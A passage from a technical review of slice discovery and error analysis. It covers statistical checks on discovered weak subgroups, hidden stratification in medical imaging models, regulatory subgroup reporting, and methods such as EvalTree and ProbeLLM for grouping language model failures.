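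To count false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. They also simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern to see how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 15-point difference confirmed | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed questions | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
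| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS gave more false reports than Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check, mainly because it used few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, any property with a larger difference than every decoy gets an estimated false share of zero. If all 141 were independent and unrelated to the errors, one of the 41 properties would have the largest difference 29% of the time (41/141). In the shuffled LongBench data, at least one property passed discovery 23% of the time. In a similar run, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of properties, the study gives no reason to prefer decoys to permutation tests with Benjamini–Hochberg.

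As the last two columns show, "none confirmed" is weak evidence that a model has no weak slices. An audit the size of the LongBench sample would miss a 15-point difference 96% of the time. A developer who reports such an audit should therefore state the smallest weakness it could have reliably detected.

### How many examples a 10-point gap requires

An analyst can estimate the necessary sample before collecting data. Let p₁ be the error rate in the slice, p₀ the rate elsewhere, δ the difference between them and π the slice's share of the data. The standard error of a difference between two groups leads to a total sample of about

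N = (z_α + z_β)² / δ² · [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. A Bonferroni correction for 100 slices raises z_α to 3.48. The table gives rounded results for error rates of 30% in the slice and 20% elsewhere.

| Slice's share of the data | One slice: examples in slice | One slice: total | 100 slices: examples in each | 100 slices: total |
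| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 290 | 580 | 690 | 1,380 |
| 5% | 170 | 3,430 | 410 | 8,160 |
| 2% | 170 | 8,370 | 400 | 19,920 |

A test set with 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in dark clothing at night, would be large enough to detect the 10-point gap reliably if the analyst had planned to test only that slice, but too small if the slice were one of 100 candidates. The totals also assume that every example is used for the test, so a team that searches one half of its data and tests on the other needs twice as many.

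JANUS also requires a gap in error rate of at least ten percentage points on the holdout set, so a slice with a true gap of exactly ten points will fail this check about half the time, however large the sample. The planning formula of Repantis and colleagues implies that a slice with a true gap of 15 points would need about 280 holdout examples to pass 80% of the time, if half of them had the property and the error rate among the rest was 40%. Their holdout sets had 60 to 80 examples.

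### Using the same test set again

A holdout set becomes less useful each time its results influence what a team does next. If a team tests 20 new candidates a month at the 5% level, about 12 will pass by chance in a year even if no slice is weak. The problem is worse if the team rewords failed hypotheses or adjusts thresholds until something passes, because the holdout set is then part of the search. Repantis and colleagues rule out such reuse, and they do not count new splits of old results as independent confirmation.

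Teams can slow this loss by recording every test and running them all under one shared alpha-investing budget. For long investigations, including those with several users, *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* recommends the policy that always keeps part of the budget unspent. Even then, a long run of tests without a significant result leaves so little of the budget that almost no further test can reach significance, and the team needs new data.

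## Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

One diagnosis can cover diseases that look different on a scan. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A model trained on that label may miss a rare form. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this kind of failure hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. According to *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, by Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, the term comes from genetics, where it means unrecognised variation within a population that complicates analysis.

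Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon illustrate the danger with an imaginary trial in which doctors and an AI system each detect 95% of cancers. One aggressive subtype makes up 5% of the cases, and any delay in treating it shortens the patient's life. Doctors learn to watch for such a subtype even though it is rare. A model trained only on the label "cancer" has seen few examples of it and has no information about how much harm a missed case would do. The model could miss every case of the aggressive subtype and still detect 95% of cancers by finding all the others.

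### Three ways to find hidden subclasses

The full version of the study, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published in 2020, compares three approaches:

- In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test data. This cannot reveal a subclass that the experts left out, and new treatments can make the list outdated.
- In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's errors for patterns. No list is necessary, but the expert may overlook a rare subclass.
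- In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters the examples and compares the clusters' error rates. This takes less of an expert's time but works only if the subclasses lie apart in the embedding.

The researchers first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photos in 20 classes with five labelled subclasses each. A model trained only on the 20 class labels was sometimes over 30 points less accurate on a subclass than on the class as a whole. When the researchers removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole and from 78% to 64% on dolphins.

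One model for detecting hip fractures had a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detected, was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% for subtle ones. The model missed 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of those misses were among the 81 cervical fractures.

A model can do well on a rare subclass and poorly on a more common one. On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model did best on implanted metal (AUC 0.98), although only 11% of the cases showed it. It did worst on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76), which was far more common but harder to see. The original labels had also marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this weakness unimportant for patients because degenerative disease is seldom a significant or unexpected finding.

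### The chest-drain case

Error auditing produced the study's best-known result. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set so the researchers could compare the model's performance with and without them. In the table, the positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly classified as negative.

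| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 | 94% | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so they are at little risk from the condition, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. In this test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mainly reflected patients who no longer needed the model. A larger test set from the same hospitals would have the same problem, because it would include many treated patients.

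The 80% figure is uncertain, however. *Slicing Through Bias* used different drain labels, supplied by radiologists and non-experts, for 3,543 collapsed lungs from the same collection. According to these labels, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked whether a simple algorithm could have found the pattern. They clustered the model's embeddings of the collapsed lungs with k-means and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the first and 84% of the second. The same procedure failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. The researchers already knew which subclasses to look for, so the experiment does not show that a doctor would have recognised the missing drains from the clusters alone.

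A later study by Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), suggests that broader training can prevent the problem. They tested a commercial chest X-ray model on subgroups of patients defined by features such as drains, rib fractures and whether the patient was upright. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form. The study treated an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and the model's performance in every subgroup was statistically non-inferior to its overall performance. This is good evidence about drains, but the study could test only subgroups that people had already thought to check.

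### Explaining a gap between men and women

Several earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Researchers had suspected that breast shadows caused the difference but found little evidence for this. *Slicing Through Bias* used slice discovery to look for another cause.

One method clusters the tested model's embeddings, separately for patients with and without the disease. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the correct answer (0 or 1). The researchers compared the best and worst clusters and suspected that chest drains influenced the model's predictions. They found that the model was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

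In CheXpert, another public collection, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The model's AUC differed significantly between the sexes in an ordinary test set, but not in one where the same proportion of men and women had drains. This suggests that much of the gap came from the drains, although the patients' other illnesses may also have contributed.

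The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate, and noticed ECG cables in many of the pictures. They labelled 100 images from each of four clusters to check:

| Patients | ECG cables in the worst cluster | ECG cables in the best cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A model that treats the cables as a sign of disease would be expected to show this pattern. Clustering saved the researchers from labelling the whole collection. The evidence for this second shortcut is weaker, however, because they were not radiologists and report no test with balanced cables like the one for drains.

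### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, asked whether slice discovery could monitor deployed medical models. They simplified Domino by clustering only CLIP's embeddings and the tested model's predictions, without the correct diagnoses, so a hospital can assign a new patient to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis.

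They first added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays, more often to those of patients with the disease. The method separated all four combinations of marks, and its groups reflected the model's true accuracy on each. This was an easy test because the marks were conspicuous.

Their larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), covers 223,228 chest X-rays from an expanded version of CheXpert. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the images to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used another 10% to form 15 groups and measured the model's performance on the remaining 10%, which avoids selection bias.

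Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across the 17 groups defined by metadata, such as age, sex or other illnesses. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the discovered groups and 8 of the metadata groups differed significantly from accuracy on the other images.

To describe the groups, Bissoto and colleagues compared how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside each group. The groups were most strongly linked to how the hospital had taken the image. Side and front views fell into different groups, as did the two kinds of front view. In the posterior-anterior (PA) projection, the X-rays enter through the patient's back. In the anterior-posterior (AP) projection, they enter through the chest, which makes the heart look larger. Other profiles included support devices such as tubes, and one included pacemakers. The table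 shows seven of the groups.

| Group | Profile | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All test images | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
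| A2 | Side view, unknown | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men, high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A7 | PA, unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

"Unknown" means that the recorded attributes did not fully explain what the images had in common. It appears in seven of the 15 profiles.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

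The worst group, A5, consists almost entirely of images that the model labelled positive. About 61% of these patients had an enlarged heart, so the model was right about that often. Its positive answers in A5 were no less reliable than usual, since an estimate from the overall figures puts the share of all its positive answers that were right at about 58%.

Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it can produce large gaps in accuracy between clusters even when the model is equally good on every kind of patient. Suppose a model has the sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 94% from the table for every kind of patient. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have an enlarged heart, about the share the overall figures imply. The model flags about 70 of them, along with 51 of the other 850. Grouping the patients only by its prediction gives an accuracy of 58% for the 121 it flagged and 91% for the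 879 it did not, which is close to the study's range of 61% to 92%.

The 2025 results also point to this effect. The gap between the best and worst groups grew when Bissoto and colleagues gave the predictions more weight. On photos of skin lesions, where they used five times the weight they used for X-rays, they found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. The model must have labelled nearly all the harmless lesions malignant, so the group consists mainly of false alarms.

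Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends on how common the disease is in each group. They reply that measures that don't depend on prevalence also varied, with sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89. But these measures still depend on how the clustering used the predictions. In the example with 1,000 patients, sensitivity is 100% in the flagged group and 0% in the other.

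AUC is less sensitive to this problem but can still be affected. Most patients in A5 received high scores from the model, so the group has few of the easy comparisons between a clearly enlarged heart and a clearly normal one. A5 was also the only group for which the researchers report a significant difference in AUC.

Some groups may still reflect real weaknesses. A2 and another group, A1, both consist of side views, but the model did worse on A2 in sensitivity (0.36 against 0.44), specificity (0.93 against 0.97) and AUC (0.80 against 0.87). Predicting "positive" more often would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so it cannot explain why both are lower. But A1 contains many patients with no other findings, so it may simply be easier to classify. The researchers could test how much the predictions affect the grouping by clustering again without them, or by comparing the 15 groups with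 groups based on predictions alone.

### From a profile to a patient

The profiles describe tendencies and do not define the groups. An attribute entered a profile if its effect size, Cohen's h, was at least 0.3 in either direction and statistically significant. For two proportions p₁ and p₂,

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Men make up 59% of the test images. If they also make up 59% of the images outside a group, the group needs to be only 73% men for its profile to include "men".

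Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors should review patients who match the profile of a weak group, but these profiles can be too broad to identify the group. In a second run with BiomedCLIP, an embedding model trained on biomedical images and text, one group's profile was "older patients", and sensitivity in that group was 0.17. But sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 0.45, close to the overall 0.47. Patients over 60 accounted for 55% of the test images, so a rule based on age would send more than half of all cases to a doctor without singling out the weak group. Similarly, sensitivity was 0.10 in the group profiled as men with a high body mass index, but 0.47 for all patients with an index above 40.

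The same question applies to the pacemaker group. It had the second-lowest accuracy, and the researchers suspected that pacemakers misled the model. But its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the whole test set. On the 200 test images with separate pacemaker labels, balanced accuracy was also 0.70 before the researchers retrained the model. By this measure, the model was not weak on patients with pacemakers.

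Instead of relying on the profiles, a hospital could have the program assign each new image directly to a group. A doctor would then learn that the image belongs to a group with known results, but not why the model struggles there. The groups also depend on the embedding. BiomedCLIP again produced a group of positive predictions with an accuracy of 0.61 and a group with pacemakers, but it linked four groups to lung diseases and none to body mass index.

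### What manufacturers report and regulators ask

Most published tests of medical AI do not compare results across even basic patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 reported results by age, sex or ethnicity along with the number of patients in each group. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

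The review also calculates how low a subgroup's sensitivity could be for a given average. If S is the overall sensitivity and x the subgroup's share of the patients with the disease, the minimum is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

One widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%. Even with that average, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% if they make up 47% of the patients, and its sensitivity for a group that makes up 14% could be zero. Many datasets are too small to check for such differences afterwards. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets had too few patients for a reliable comparison by sex.

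Regulatory documents have similar gaps. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. The public summaries for 60 of them (8.7%) gave separate results for patient groups. The share was 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% for later ones. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan had results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three (15%) had results by scanner manufacturer.

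The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft also recommends planning subgroup analyses in advance, including analyses by disease variables, clinical site and imaging equipment. Even the final guidance would not be binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA listed finishing the guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months.

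In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance throughout its life and to look for situations that put patients at greater risk. Bissoto and colleagues argue that slice discovery could help manufacturers do this. They also cite TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, as part of a growing emphasis on detailed subgroup analysis.

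Breaking down results by age, sex and ethnicity would not have revealed the chest-drain problem. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that medical associations draw up a short list of "subsets of concern" for each task, and that regulators require results for each subset. For detecting collapsed lungs, the list would include patients without a drain. Error audits after a product's release could add new subsets. Slice discovery could also suggest subsets, if a doctor can identify what the images in a slice have in common and a new test confirms the weakness.

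Even a complete report that shows no difference is not conclusive. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, points out that the auditor may have examined the wrong attributes or groups that were too small.

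## Grouping language model failures on questions with known answers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can receive any question and write any answer. One benchmark may mix algebra, law and programming, and the subject is often the only attribute recorded for each question. If every question has a known answer, a program can still identify the errors, and an analyst can cluster them by the text of the questions. However, these clusters mostly reflect topics, and errors on the same topic can have different causes.

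*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north. London is about six degrees further north, but Montreal has much colder winters, so the model may associate cold places with the north. GPT-5 also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south.

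Now suppose a model states both latitudes correctly, 51.5° for London and 45.5° for Montreal, but gives the difference as seven degrees. This error involves the same two cities, but its cause is faulty subtraction, so more geography in the training data would not fix it. A model makes a mistake more like the first one if it answers that a litre of cooking oil weighs more than a litre of water because oil is thicker. In both cases the model confuses the property in the question with a related one, though the topics are unrelated.

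*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a failure mode on this difference between how a model fails and what the input is about. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes testing a suspected mechanism by adding the condition to problems the model solved, removing it from problems the model failed, and checking whether the results change. For the London question, an analyst could replace Montreal with Milan, which has almost the same latitude but milder winters. A correct answer would support the temperature explanation, although the model might simply know that Italy lies south of England.

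### A tree of capabilities

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, group questions by the skill needed to answer them. Their method builds a tree from a benchmark in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each phrase.
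3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then splits each group in the same way.
4. GPT-4o mini names each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups below it.

The skill a question requires is closer to the cause of an error than the question's topic is, but EvalTree infers that skill from the question and its correct solution. It does not use the tested model's wrong answers to build the tree, so two errors with different causes can still fall into the same group.

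The user sets an accuracy threshold τ, and EvalTree tests whether the accuracy in each group is significantly below it. If the model answers c of a group's n questions correctly, the p-value is

p = Σ C(n, k) · τ^k · (1 − τ)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to c

At τ = 40% and a significance level of 5%, a group of 200 questions passes with at most 68 correct answers (34%), and a group of 20 passes with at most 3 (15%). A group of five cannot pass even if every answer is wrong. EvalTree reports a group only if all its subgroups with at least 20 questions also pass. So if a model fails at abstract algebra but can add and multiply, EvalTree checks the subgroups of "algebra" instead of reporting the whole group.

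A tree for thousands of questions requires many such tests, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for their number. They suggest allowing for it in the choice of τ, but lowering the threshold does not show how many of the remaining findings are false. They did check the groups on new questions, assigned to the tree by embedding, and accuracy in the weak groups was generally below τ. This supports the weak groups as a whole, whereas JANUS checks each finding separately on a holdout set.

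To compare methods, the researchers planted ten weaknesses in simulated results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The simulated model solved 70% of questions that involved no planted weakness, and each planted weakness in a question multiplied the model's chance of solving it by 0.2. One baseline, TextDiff, shows a language model 50 failed and 50 solved questions and asks it for possible weaknesses. Another, QualEval, creates a single list of 20 capabilities and assigns each question to two of them. In the table, precision measures the extent to which the questions that a method's descriptions cover involve a planted weakness, and recall measures how completely the descriptions cover the planted weaknesses.

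| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The baselines lost precision because their descriptions were too broad. For example, one planted weakness was in using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. TextDiff's description covered polynomials and their roots in general, while EvalTree's was specific to the formulas. All ten planted weaknesses were mathematical skills, so the test does not show whether EvalTree can find a cause that affects many skills, such as careless reading.

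Descriptions of weaknesses found in real results can still be too broad. Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.7% of the MATH test questions. On questions matching three of the weaknesses EvalTree reported for it, accuracy was 16.7% for polynomials with complex roots, 25.0% for recursive sequences and 46.5% for numeral systems, which is only 2.2 percentage points below its overall accuracy. A language model picked the matching questions by description alone, so they may have covered more than the original group.

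A model can also appear weak on a group because of how responses are scored. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses and there is no answer key. In a group about ethical and sensitive communication, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. A moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the prompts in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When only one of the two responses was toxic, voters in this group preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 ranked low largely because it refused toxic requests.

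### Searching for new failures

EvalTree can find only weaknesses that an existing benchmark covers. ProbeLLM, the method by Huang and colleagues, starts from benchmark questions that a model got wrong and generates new ones. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides a limited number of trials between promising branches and little-explored ones. Each node in the tree is a question the model has already answered. From there, the search either changes details of the question, to see whether the error recurs, or moves to a topic unlike those already covered. To choose the next node v below a node u, it maximises

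p̂(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here p̂(v) is the share of follow-up questions from v that the model got wrong, N counts the follow-ups from a node, and β sets the weight of exploration. Suppose u has 20 follow-ups and β is 0.5. A node with 6 errors in 10 follow-ups scores 0.87, while one with 1 error in 2 scores 1.11. The search tries the second node next because its error rate is still uncertain after only two results.

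A language model writes each question, using web searches and Python programs to check the answer. After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures as follows:

1. A language model compares the wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
2. An embedding model encodes the question and this description together, so that similar errors can lie close together as well as similar topics.
3. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups dense regions and leaves isolated cases out.
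4. A language model describes each cluster from a few central failures and a few at its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.

The correct answers in the last step help show the limits of the weakness. For the geography errors, a correct answer about London and Milan would be evidence against the description "fails at comparing latitudes". Checking correct answers resembles the search for counterexamples that Johnson and colleagues recommended, but a few selected successes do not give an error rate.

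Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 trials for each of five benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect, which asks harder questions about topics where the model did badly, and PAIR, which rewrites questions to provoke worse answers. The table shows the share of generated questions that the model got wrong.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
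| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (basic Python programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The search produces errors efficiently, but grouping them is harder. Across five models, HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of the cases ungrouped. The clusters also depended on HDBSCAN's settings. When at least one setting put two failures in the same cluster, on average 55% to 82% of the settings did so, depending on the model.

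Five people with a background in computer science checked samples of the output. They judged about 94% of the answer keys correct and, on average, rated the cluster descriptions above 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. They also saw sets of five failures, one of them from a different cluster, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but a shared topic can make the odd one easy to spot even if the other four errors have different causes. One cluster for GPT-5.2, for example, was named "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which is a topic. To establish that this cluster reflects a failure mode, researchers would need to identify the mistake and show that it recurs when the subject changes.

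### Grouping tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them. If the same models fail on two tasks, the tasks may require the same missing ability even though their texts look different. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 on which at least one of four frontier models failed. Each task is represented by a vector that combines the results of 18 models, weighted 0.9, with an embedding of the task's text, weighted 0.1. HDBSCAN then clusters the tasks, and GPT-5.4 names each cluster from five typical members. The final version has 25 clusters, most of which contain tasks from several benchmarks.

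The study measures how well separated the clusters are with the silhouette score. For each task, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other tasks in its cluster and b the average distance to tasks in the nearest other cluster. The average was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. To check whether chance could explain it, Saban kept the clusters fixed and shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. In a repeat run with 23 clusters, the real data scored 0.14, while the shuffled data averaged −0.085 and never reached the real score.

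This test is too easy to pass. The algorithm chose the clusters to fit the real data, so they would fit shuffled data worse even if the original grouping were arbitrary. A stricter test would rerun the clustering on each shuffled dataset, but Saban thought this would take too much computation. Filling in missing data may also have added structure. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. Tasks from those benchmarks therefore share twelve artificial values. Shuffling each model's results separately would destroy this pattern.

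In a more demanding, practical test, Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters from hardest to easiest for the omitted model. Kendall's τ measures how well this ranking agrees with the one based on all the tasks. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Tasks sampled | At random | Spread across benchmarks | Most uncertain tasks | Spread across clusters |
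| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Sampling from the clusters helped most with 50 tasks and had no clear advantage with 100 or more. The target was a ranking of the same clusters, which favours sampling by cluster. In a separate test, Saban used the results of the most similar other model to predict which clusters the omitted model would mostly fail. These predictions had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote among the other models.

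Some of the failures behind the clusters look like scoring faults. By the study's counts, all four frontier models failed 453 of the 500 MBPP problems, which are mostly basic Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 MMLU questions. In a cluster on business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while the older Llama-3 70B failed only 7%. The clusters include only tasks that a frontier model failed, which exaggerates this gap, but the MBPP figure covers all the sampled problems, so this selection cannot explain it. Saban scored the frontier models with the study's own programs and took the Llama results from a public leaderboard, so a difference in scoring is a likely cause.

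Even with correct scores, shared failures reveal little about tasks that nearly every model fails. The twelve leaderboard models have no MBPP results, so the 453 MBPP problems can differ only in whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved them, and the four resulting patterns are far too few to distinguish the possible causes of failure. The cluster names are also uncertain. When GPT-5.4-nano checked an earlier version with 15 clusters, it rated 55% of the sampled tasks as fitting their cluster's name, but 93% of those in arithmetic clusters.

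### Learning a slice from a few labels

A person who has noticed one error can often recognise others of the same kind. In active slice discovery, Zhang, Wald and colleagues use these judgements to train a classifier that recognises members of the slice. The classifier starts from a few labelled examples. The program then picks an example the classifier is least certain about, a person decides whether it belongs to the slice, and the program uses the answer to train the classifier further. An annotator could accept the question about Ulaanbaatar and Paris as similar to the one about London and Montreal, and reject the subtraction error even though it shares their topic.

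The researchers tested the idea on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. They compared two representations of the comments, both taken from inside Llama 3.1 8B. One was an ordinary embedding. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The table shows the best results for the slice "disagree", defined by readers' reactions to a comment.

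| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embedding | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result needed only 2% of the 12,504 available labels. Sparse features helped the linear classifier, which needs little tuning, but not the neural network. Slices about women or Christians were easier and took a few hundred labels, probably because such comments share vocabulary. For "disagree" and "sad", the linear classifier hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

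Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If 80% of comments lie outside it, a classifier that always answers "no" is 80% accurate. The dataset's creators had also defined these slices in advance, by subject or reader reaction. The experiment therefore shows that, with few resources, a program can learn to recognize a known group, but not that it can find an unsuspected group or sort errors by cause.

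### Searched-for error rates and replaced models

ProbeLLM's error rates do not estimate how often a model fails in use. Suppose a model fails half of the questions in a niche that makes up 1% of its use, and 2% of all other questions. Its error rate in use is about 2.5%, but the error rate in a search with 60 of its 100 questions in the niche would be about 31%.

The error rate also depends on which model writes the questions. With the same four starting benchmarks, GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. To estimate the error rate in actual use, a developer has to measure errors on a representative sample of users' questions that fit a discovered description.

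Huang and colleagues also applied the search to successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Average error rate | Failure clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 5 |

Each model answered a different set of generated questions, so the results are not directly comparable, but the decline still shows how quickly a list of weaknesses goes out of date. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 as well. Llama 3.1's trouble with complex roots and GPT-5's mistake about Montreal may not carry over to those models' successors.

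The comparisons between methods are likely to last longer, because EvalTree's advantage in precision came from simulated results and ProbeLLM's use of nearby successes does not depend on a particular model. Even so, a method may stop working on a given benchmark once models make few errors on it. Yang measured 98.5% accuracy for Qwen3.5-Plus on 200 MATH questions. At that rate, 4,000 questions would produce about 60 errors. With an accuracy threshold of 40%, EvalTree could report a group only if the model answered more than 60% of its questions incorrectly, so an analyst would need harder questions to find the model's remaining weaknesses.

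## Grouping failures in conversations and agent transcripts

EvalTree and ProbeLLM compare a model's answers with known correct ones. When people ask a chatbot to plan a holiday or an agent to repair a program, there is usually a transcript but no answer key. A language model must therefore judge whether something went wrong before the failures can be grouped, and its mistakes carry over into the groups.

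### From transcripts to named clusters

In most methods, the judge reads each conversation, or a language model's summary of it, and describes every suspected failure in a sentence or two. Much as in ProbeLLM, a program then embeds and clusters the descriptions, and a language model names each cluster. Finally, the program counts the conversations in each cluster.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, analysed 400 conversations in which two copies of GPT-4o solved a puzzle together. GPT-4o also judged the conversations and wrote 1,621 descriptions of errors. It used general terms, such as "The agents repeated a failed approach without variation", so that the vocabulary of a particular puzzle would not determine the clusters. The researchers had a clustering algorithm form three clusters and split each in two, then revised the names GPT-4o proposed.

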